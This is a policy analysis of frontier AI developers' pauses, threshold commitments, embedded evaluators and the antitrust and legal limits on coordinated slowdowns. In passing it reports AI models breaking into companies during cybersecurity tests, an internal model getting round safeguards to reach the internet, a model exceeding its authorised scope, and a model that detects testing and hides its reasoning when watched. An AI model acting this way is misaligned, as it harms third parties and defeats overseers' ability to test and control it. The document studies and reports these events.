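No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as a concession. Google kept training its first Gemini model, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Yet no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months the letter asked for, so the releases alone could have made it look as if developers had paused.

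An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, reports that Amodei declined to sign because he worried that slowing AI could do more harm than good. He later wrote that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so looking for such dangers in them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a later pause is more useful because researchers have more to study. But it also costs the companies more, since they have far more revenue at stake.

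### Promises to stop at a threshold

The leading developers then made a different kind of promise, known as an if-then commitment. The developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to stop if it cannot add them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk even with safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

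Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these commitments as often vague, thinly justified and openly preliminary. He defends publishing them early and revising them often, much as companies do with products, because thorough research on the risks could take decades. That is a reasonable way to learn to manage a new danger, but it makes for a weak promise, because a developer that gets close to a limit can revise it.

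The policies sometimes affected what companies did. In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, says that competitors were rushing to release models and that Amodei was closing an investment that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release anyway. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, but he did not have to decide whether to withhold a model that had failed the tests.

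OpenAI came closer to that choice in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The release did not clearly break OpenAI's 2023 promise, which concerned the danger remaining after safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI had also replaced the framework that contained the promise.

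The tests themselves were a bigger problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to stop there offers little protection unless the developer also promises to stop when the tests are inconclusive.

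### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy has had an exception for competitors from the start, and the exception has grown. In 2023 it covered only extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another frontier developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now delay only if it had a significant lead, and only until it no longer had that lead or had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

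OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which summarizes the incentive fairly but leaves out some conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's.

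Such exceptions address Amodei's worry about leaving development to careless rivals, but they can also let one developer's failure spread to the others. Suppose each of five developers has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, whatever the others do. On average, 4.5 keep them. Now suppose that if any developer drops its safeguards, the exceptions allow the other four to do the same, and they all do. There is then a 59% chance that all five keep their safeguards and a 41% chance that none do, so the average falls to about three.

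A conditional promise can also prevent failures, because a developer has less to gain by cutting corners if it expects its rivals to do the same. The threat of retaliation supports restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. This works only if developers agree on what counts as a failure, and they could easily disagree about which safeguards are "comparable".

Anthropic's policy requires it to stop only if it has a significant lead, a condition that is harder to defend as a way of producing restraint. If no developer has a significant lead, as seemed to be the case in October 2026, none with a policy like Anthropic's has to stop, however dangerous the models are. But this also suggests that Anthropic's later delay of its next model went beyond what its policy required.

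### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in the following months. Most of the details come from the two companies themselves.

| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's skill at hacking | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Preparations to release Astra, and existing products | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning. The large run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI |
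| Anthropic, August | Came after it found that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Other training, and existing products | Several weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps the companies that ran the tests |
| OpenAI, September | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Apparently, existing products | Open-ended, until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | OpenAI |
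| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and work on other models | Indefinite | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic, new releases, announced in November | Its methods of detecting misuse were not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until detection improves | Customers |
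| Anthropic, pre-training, November | No incident. Anthropic said it wanted a higher standard of safety | Pre-training of its next model | Other research, and existing products | At least six weeks | Anthropic, with some support from its prospectus |

Anthropic discovered Claude's attacks when it reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic described the resulting holds on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. KTVU also lists the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's researchers had worried about. Eadicicco (2026) reports the general hold on Anthropic's releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

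In most of these holds, a company found a fault, stopped the affected work and planned to restart once it had fixed the fault. Such repairs can prevent serious accidents, but they don't commit a company to slower progress afterward. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. By late November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI stayed at the front despite shelving that model's predecessor.

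Unlike the other holds, the delay to Anthropic's pre-training was not a response to an incident. It is the only hold in the table that a developer presented mainly as a way to pace development.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei explained why he now wanted to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable group might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his view that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

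Amodei proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei thought agreements between companies might need government support, partly because of antitrust law. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also briefly raised the idea of a worldwide pause while governments worked out an agreement, but thought such an agreement unlikely.

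His second essay, published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done in the meantime. Besides delaying pre-training and holding back new releases, it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that they include some of its senior technical team leaders. Before using major new algorithms in training, Anthropic is also checking whether they would make its models harder to monitor.

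The essay's most novel measure is that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one, and it gives safety researchers a two-week head start. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and calls it an experiment.

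Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model during the 14-day wait, so the setback depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the wait sets the work back by about 1.3 days. If it would double the speed, the setback is seven days. The rule slows progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to understand it. But 14 days is far shorter than the wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

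Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards in addition to the limits on AI's capability mentioned earlier. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and it asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement has no numerical limit, no timetable and no body to enforce it. In the same statement, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A developer could endorse both ideas without changing its plans for this year.

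Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which is much more time than Anthropic has given up. It equals roughly nine to 17 six-week delays, even on the generous assumption that delaying one training run by six weeks slows everything by six weeks. Amodei would presumably answer that no company can provide that much time alone, which is why he wants legislation.

### What the other developers did meanwhile

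Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Google's releases did not noticeably slow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei most wanted to slow. Google also disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

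Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's company does not seem to have announced a pause.

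Chinese developers also carried on. Xiaomi, for example, released a new open-weight model in September. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The reaction was unsurprising, since the plan included export controls and a larger American lead. It suggests that a unilateral American slowdown with such measures won't by itself persuade China to join.

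Amodei thinks one company's good practices can spread through ordinary competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterwards. thezvi finds the mechanism useful but warns that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. thezvi's larger objection is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence.

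The evidence from 2026 fits a modest version of Amodei's theory. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within days. Nobody is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day wait, though both became widely known only on 30 November. Inviting evaluators takes some effort and exposes some confidential information, while a long delay could lose a company its lead, so inviting evaluators might well spread faster.

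### Could the delay be for show?

Tech Trenches makes the fullest sceptical case against Anthropic's delay. It objects that outsiders cannot check the dates, and points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The listing raised $81 billion, and the second essay followed 11 days later.

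Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October before the postponed run would have started, is the best evidence that a delay took place. As Tech Trenches quotes it, Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. The decision therefore came before the listing. Anthropic disclosed it among the risks to investors, where a delay counted as bad news, and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

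The prospectus is weaker evidence about the reason for the delay. Training runs can start late because chips arrive late or data is not ready, and a company could present such a delay as a safety measure. A false explanation would also carry legal risk, but would be much harder to disprove than a false date.

Anthropic never promised to stop selling existing models, so it did not break a promise by continuing to ship products. But it put the burden of restraint on a future product rather than on the ones that were earning money before the listing. The hold on general releases is different because it keeps new models from most customers. If it lasts for months, it may well cost Anthropic more than the delay to pre-training.

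Timing alone is poor evidence of a publicity campaign. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have all come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. Between the two essays, Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked well timed.

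Anthropic's share price does not settle the question either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI. Investors may have thought the delay was trivial, or that a reputation for safety would help the company more than losing six weeks would hurt it. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

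### What a costly delay can signal

A delay can show that a developer is serious about safety if a developer that was not serious would lose more by delaying than it gained. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth 5 units to any company, through easier recruitment, friendlier regulators and more trusting customers. A company that cares only about winning loses 7 units from a six-week delay, while a careful company loses only 3 because it values the extra safety work. Only the careful company delays, so outsiders can tell which kind it is. If the company that cares only about winning lost 4 units instead, both would delay and outsiders would learn nothing.

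The sceptics and Anthropic's defenders therefore disagree mainly about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei regards six weeks as substantial. But if Lifland is right that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a company that cared only about winning could easily accept it. Moving more than 100 technical staff is harder to dismiss, especially if they include people who led work on capabilities, though some of the security work also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets.

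OpenAI made some sacrifices too. In September it postponed its stock-market listing beyond the end of the year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Their holds came at different times, with OpenAI's mostly in August and September and Anthropic's pre-training delay from November, so neither faced a fully active rival for the whole period. There is no sign that they coordinated the timing.

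Even if rivals saw a clear signal that a developer was sincere, they would not know how long the sincerity would last. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion or why it would then act on it. Anthropic's 2023 policy at least tied the promise to published thresholds. The newer promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot observe.

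### How far embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its stated practices, to report incidents, and to examine both the company's training methods and its finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

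Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to the nonprofit METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are meant to see that evidence and share their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio,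 a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on biological and chemical weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The first substantial result came on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The finding was awkward for a company asking others to slow down, although investors may have welcomed it two weeks before the listing. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

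Critics doubt that the arrangement amounts to employee-like access. thezvi thinks the promise has not been entirely kept, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He contrasts them with the larger rotating teams that examine big banks. Based on LinkedIn figures from July, Anthropic had over 900 people for each evaluator. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and could presumably choose others if it disliked the results.

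Six people are still enough for some jobs, such as checking whether a large pre-training run has begun, which is much easier than judging whether a whole company is safe. The 14-day wait would be harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a piece of research is meant to improve safety or capabilities. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but according to Tech Trenches he does not say that anyone is checking the 14 days or recording which jobs use a new model. Anthropic could remove a good deal of doubt by letting METR publish the date pre-training starts and a summary of which jobs use the new model.

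### Longer than anyone has tried

Frontier developers showed in 2026 that they can choose to delay valuable work when no law requires it. In 2023, no leading developer announced a pause. But the 2026 training holds of known length lasted weeks, and each company could end its own hold when it liked. In the longest known hold on a release, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public from February to June but could still use the model internally.

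A successful six-week delay provides little evidence about how a developer would behave during a halt of a year or more, when it would be under much greater pressure. In the first few weeks, it can still sell models that are close to the best available. After several months, its customers may leave for better ones, its researchers may want to work somewhere that is still training large models, and its shareholders may demand a change of policy.

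Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. If he extended it by several months while Google and OpenAI released better models, that would be the first real test of whether a leading developer will keep holding back as its rivals advance.

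## What governments may order, permit or forbid

Anthropic could extend its delay with less fear of falling behind if Google and OpenAI agreed to wait too, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's basic competition law since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A government that wants developers to hold back can permit them to agree, or make an agreement unnecessary by giving them all the same order.

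### Slowing down together and sharing safety findings

Taken literally, section 1 would ban most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, are illegal *per se*, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement was made, the competitors cannot defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each one's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

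The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because the developers would be promising each other to improve their products more slowly. A court would probably be more lenient toward developers who jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables, since they would still be competing to build the best model.

Some agreements fall in between. Suppose five developers share a testing centre and agree not to release any model until the centre has finished testing it. The agreement delays releases, but only as part of a joint project that customers may value, so a court might apply the rule of reason. If the developers also agreed to limit the compute used for each training run, the testing project would not account for that limit, and they would face much greater legal risk.

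A good motive would probably not protect developers from antitrust liability for agreeing to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and competitors could not reverse that choice by arguing that competition was dangerous. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement on the ground that racing is dangerous.

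The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government in advance face smaller damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement to slow AI development. Congress wrote the law for companies that want to do research together, while a joint slowdown would mean agreeing to do less research.

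If developers are in a trust dilemma, the obvious way for them to gain confidence in one another is to exchange promises, but competition law may forbid that. A developer can slow down alone without breaking the law, as Anthropic did, but it then has no promise from its rivals that they will slow down too.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money.

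*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' endorsements were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

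The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could kill everyone if companies are allowed to settle safety questions by private agreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint.

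To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The companies' behaviour was not very similar anyway. Google kept releasing models, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times, mostly after incidents of their own. An executive's endorsement of an essay is not clearly a promise either. The weeks of private contact that Lehane described could matter more, depending on whether the companies discussed security flaws or release dates.

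The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to allow the separation (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

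The plaintiffs want an injunction as well as triple damages, and the injunction could matter more because it could forbid the coordination that pacing requires. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20 worth of service, triple damages would come to $600 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing, so it could easily pay that.

### Whether developers need an exemption

American competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." (A company's "moat" is whatever keeps competitors out of its market.) According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

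The Justice Department, which shares responsibility for competition law with the FTC, was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that nobody had asked for one by then, and that the department was considering whether to update its guidance to cover threats from AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

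In their 2014 guidance, the two agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of a particular intrusion, as long as they did not discuss prices, output or business plans. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could tell Google exactly how its agents had escaped from a test. But Mondaq points out that this precedent does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

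Many experts think developers need no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. The antitrust lawyer Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers do not measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

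These experts and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Most of the experts defend the right to share safety findings, which OpenAI also says it can do without a waiver. Hardly any say that competitors may lawfully agree to slow down. Because of the ruling against the engineers, one of the Chamber's contributors even doubted that officials may weigh safety against a loss of competition. If that is right, existing law allows developers to cooperate on making a given model safer, but not to agree to slow down.

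Guidance also gives less protection than an exemption. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. Judges may find the letter persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* or a later administration. The official who gives the assurance may also leave soon, since Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the antitrust division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

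Only Congress can create a new exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their technology. As described, the bill would not protect a joint slowdown.

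Developers may jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that hurt the trucking industry. Seeking legislation is therefore much safer legally for cautious companies than making a private pact.

### Would pacing create a cartel?

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, gives the fullest version of Ferguson's suspicion. Frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another. If all of them slowed down, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. Regulation would also burden new companies more than established ones, and might hurt the open-weight developers that threaten to undercut Anthropic and OpenAI.

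The magazine compares pacing with railway cartels that lobbied for published rates. Publication stopped members from giving customers secret discounts, and the magazine suspects that outside checks on AI developers would work the same way. The comparison is a good one because cartels and restraint agreements both have to detect cheating, punish it and deal with newcomers. An agreement that would work well in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing would therefore look suspicious to a competition lawyer.

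Rules would burden newcomers, but how much depends on how legislators write them. Testing that costs $20 million per model would add 20% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1% to the cost of a $2 billion one. A law could exempt developers that use little compute. The American Conservative anticipates this reply and notes that a 1930s plan for industrial cartels had a similar exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

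Amodei's defenders can point out that he wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models, which a company would be unlikely to request if it only wanted to make its business easier. An established company may still gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its challengers more. But this benefit would not show that the danger is invented. Economists have long observed that people with sincere moral reasons and people with commercial reasons often support the same regulation.

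I think the cartel charge is a strong objection to letting companies write the terms in private, but a much weaker one to public rules that apply to everyone. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a way to structure safety talks.

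### Powers to keep knowledge secret

A government that preferred secrecy to pacing would have only partial power to impose it under existing law. In the United States, officials can classify information that the government produces, pays for or otherwise controls, but they generally cannot classify what a private company discovers with its own money.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order some private inventors to keep their inventions secret. Patent officials show defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office imposes a secrecy order for up to a year, which it can renew repeatedly. Violating the order can lead to prison. Inventors who comply can ask for compensation. Thousands of these orders are in force. The act could cover a new chip or training method, but only if someone applies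 for a patent, so it doesn't affect a developer that keeps its method as a trade secret or a researcher who posts it online without applying.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The act would presumably cover a nuclear weapon design produced by an AI system, but it would not cover a method for training that system, however dangerous the system was, because the act is about nuclear technology.

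The government tested the born-secret rule against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would limit free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. In September, before an appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

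The ban lasted about six months and ended without an appeals court ruling on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. It showed that a judge will sometimes stop a publication when the feared harm is large enough. But it failed in the same way as secrecy about cryptography, because outsiders could work out the secret independently. It would be harder to define what an equivalent law for AI should cover. Officials can say fairly precisely what belongs to the design of a nuclear weapon, but an algorithmic insight that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may make a harmless one cheaper too.

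Export controls are the broadest existing tool. They apply to technical knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export to that engineer's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Export rules generally don't cover published information, so they can stop a company from privately teaching a method to a foreign partner but not from publishing it.

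Because the Constitution protects free speech, American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, meaning an order that stops someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The *Bernstein* litigation over encryption left open how far the same protection covers code. Contracts face fewer constitutional obstacles, so most secrecy in AI depends on what employees have promised their employers.

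### Powers to slow the work itself

Free speech would be less of an obstacle to a limit on training runs than to a limit on sharing ideas, because a compute limit restricts how a company uses its data centres rather than what its researchers may say. Developers might still argue that a model is a form of expression, and no court has settled that question for a frontier model.

The most flexible existing law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the US president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct the use of scarce materials and facilities, and demand information from companies. The act reaches AI research, at least for gathering information, since President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order that required this in January 2025.

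It is much less certain that a president could use the act to stop a training run. Its allocation power might allow officials to direct chips to other uses, but Congress passed the act to help industry produce more for defence. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress when an agency uses an old law to make a decision of great economic importance. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

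A permanent part of the act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case, including one brought by private plaintiffs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has used it for an agreement to limit what companies do, but a president who considered runaway AI a threat to national defence could try.

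The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require companies to pace frontier development today with "essentially no further preparation". That may be right about the practical steps, since officials would need to deal with only a few companies, which already talk to them. In June 2026 the White House got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 just by telling it to. A company that refused such an instruction and went to court would be a harder test of the government's authority.

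### What governments had chosen by December 2026

| Measure | What it asks for | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Fines |
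| European Union's AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Risk assessment, incident reports and security for the most capable models | Fines, and removal from the EU market |
| US–China dialogue, announced in September 2026 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | None |

The American government had chosen not to use most of its powers. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump described as "morally binding".

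The Accord may nevertheless acquire some indirect legal weight. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on how it expects companies to handle AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department promised not to act as a "general regulator" of AI but still intends to prosecute crimes that involve it. The memo cites the Accord's call for rigorous internal controls. If prosecutors use the Accord to judge whether a company took reasonable care, ignoring it could count against the company. That would help after a crime but would not make anyone slow down beforehand.

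California's SB 53 gives modest legal support to developers' promises by making them easier to believe while they stand. A large frontier developer must publish its safety plan and may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the plan. So if a plan contains a promise to pause, the state can fine a developer that falsely claims to have kept it. But the developer can remove the promise by changing the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

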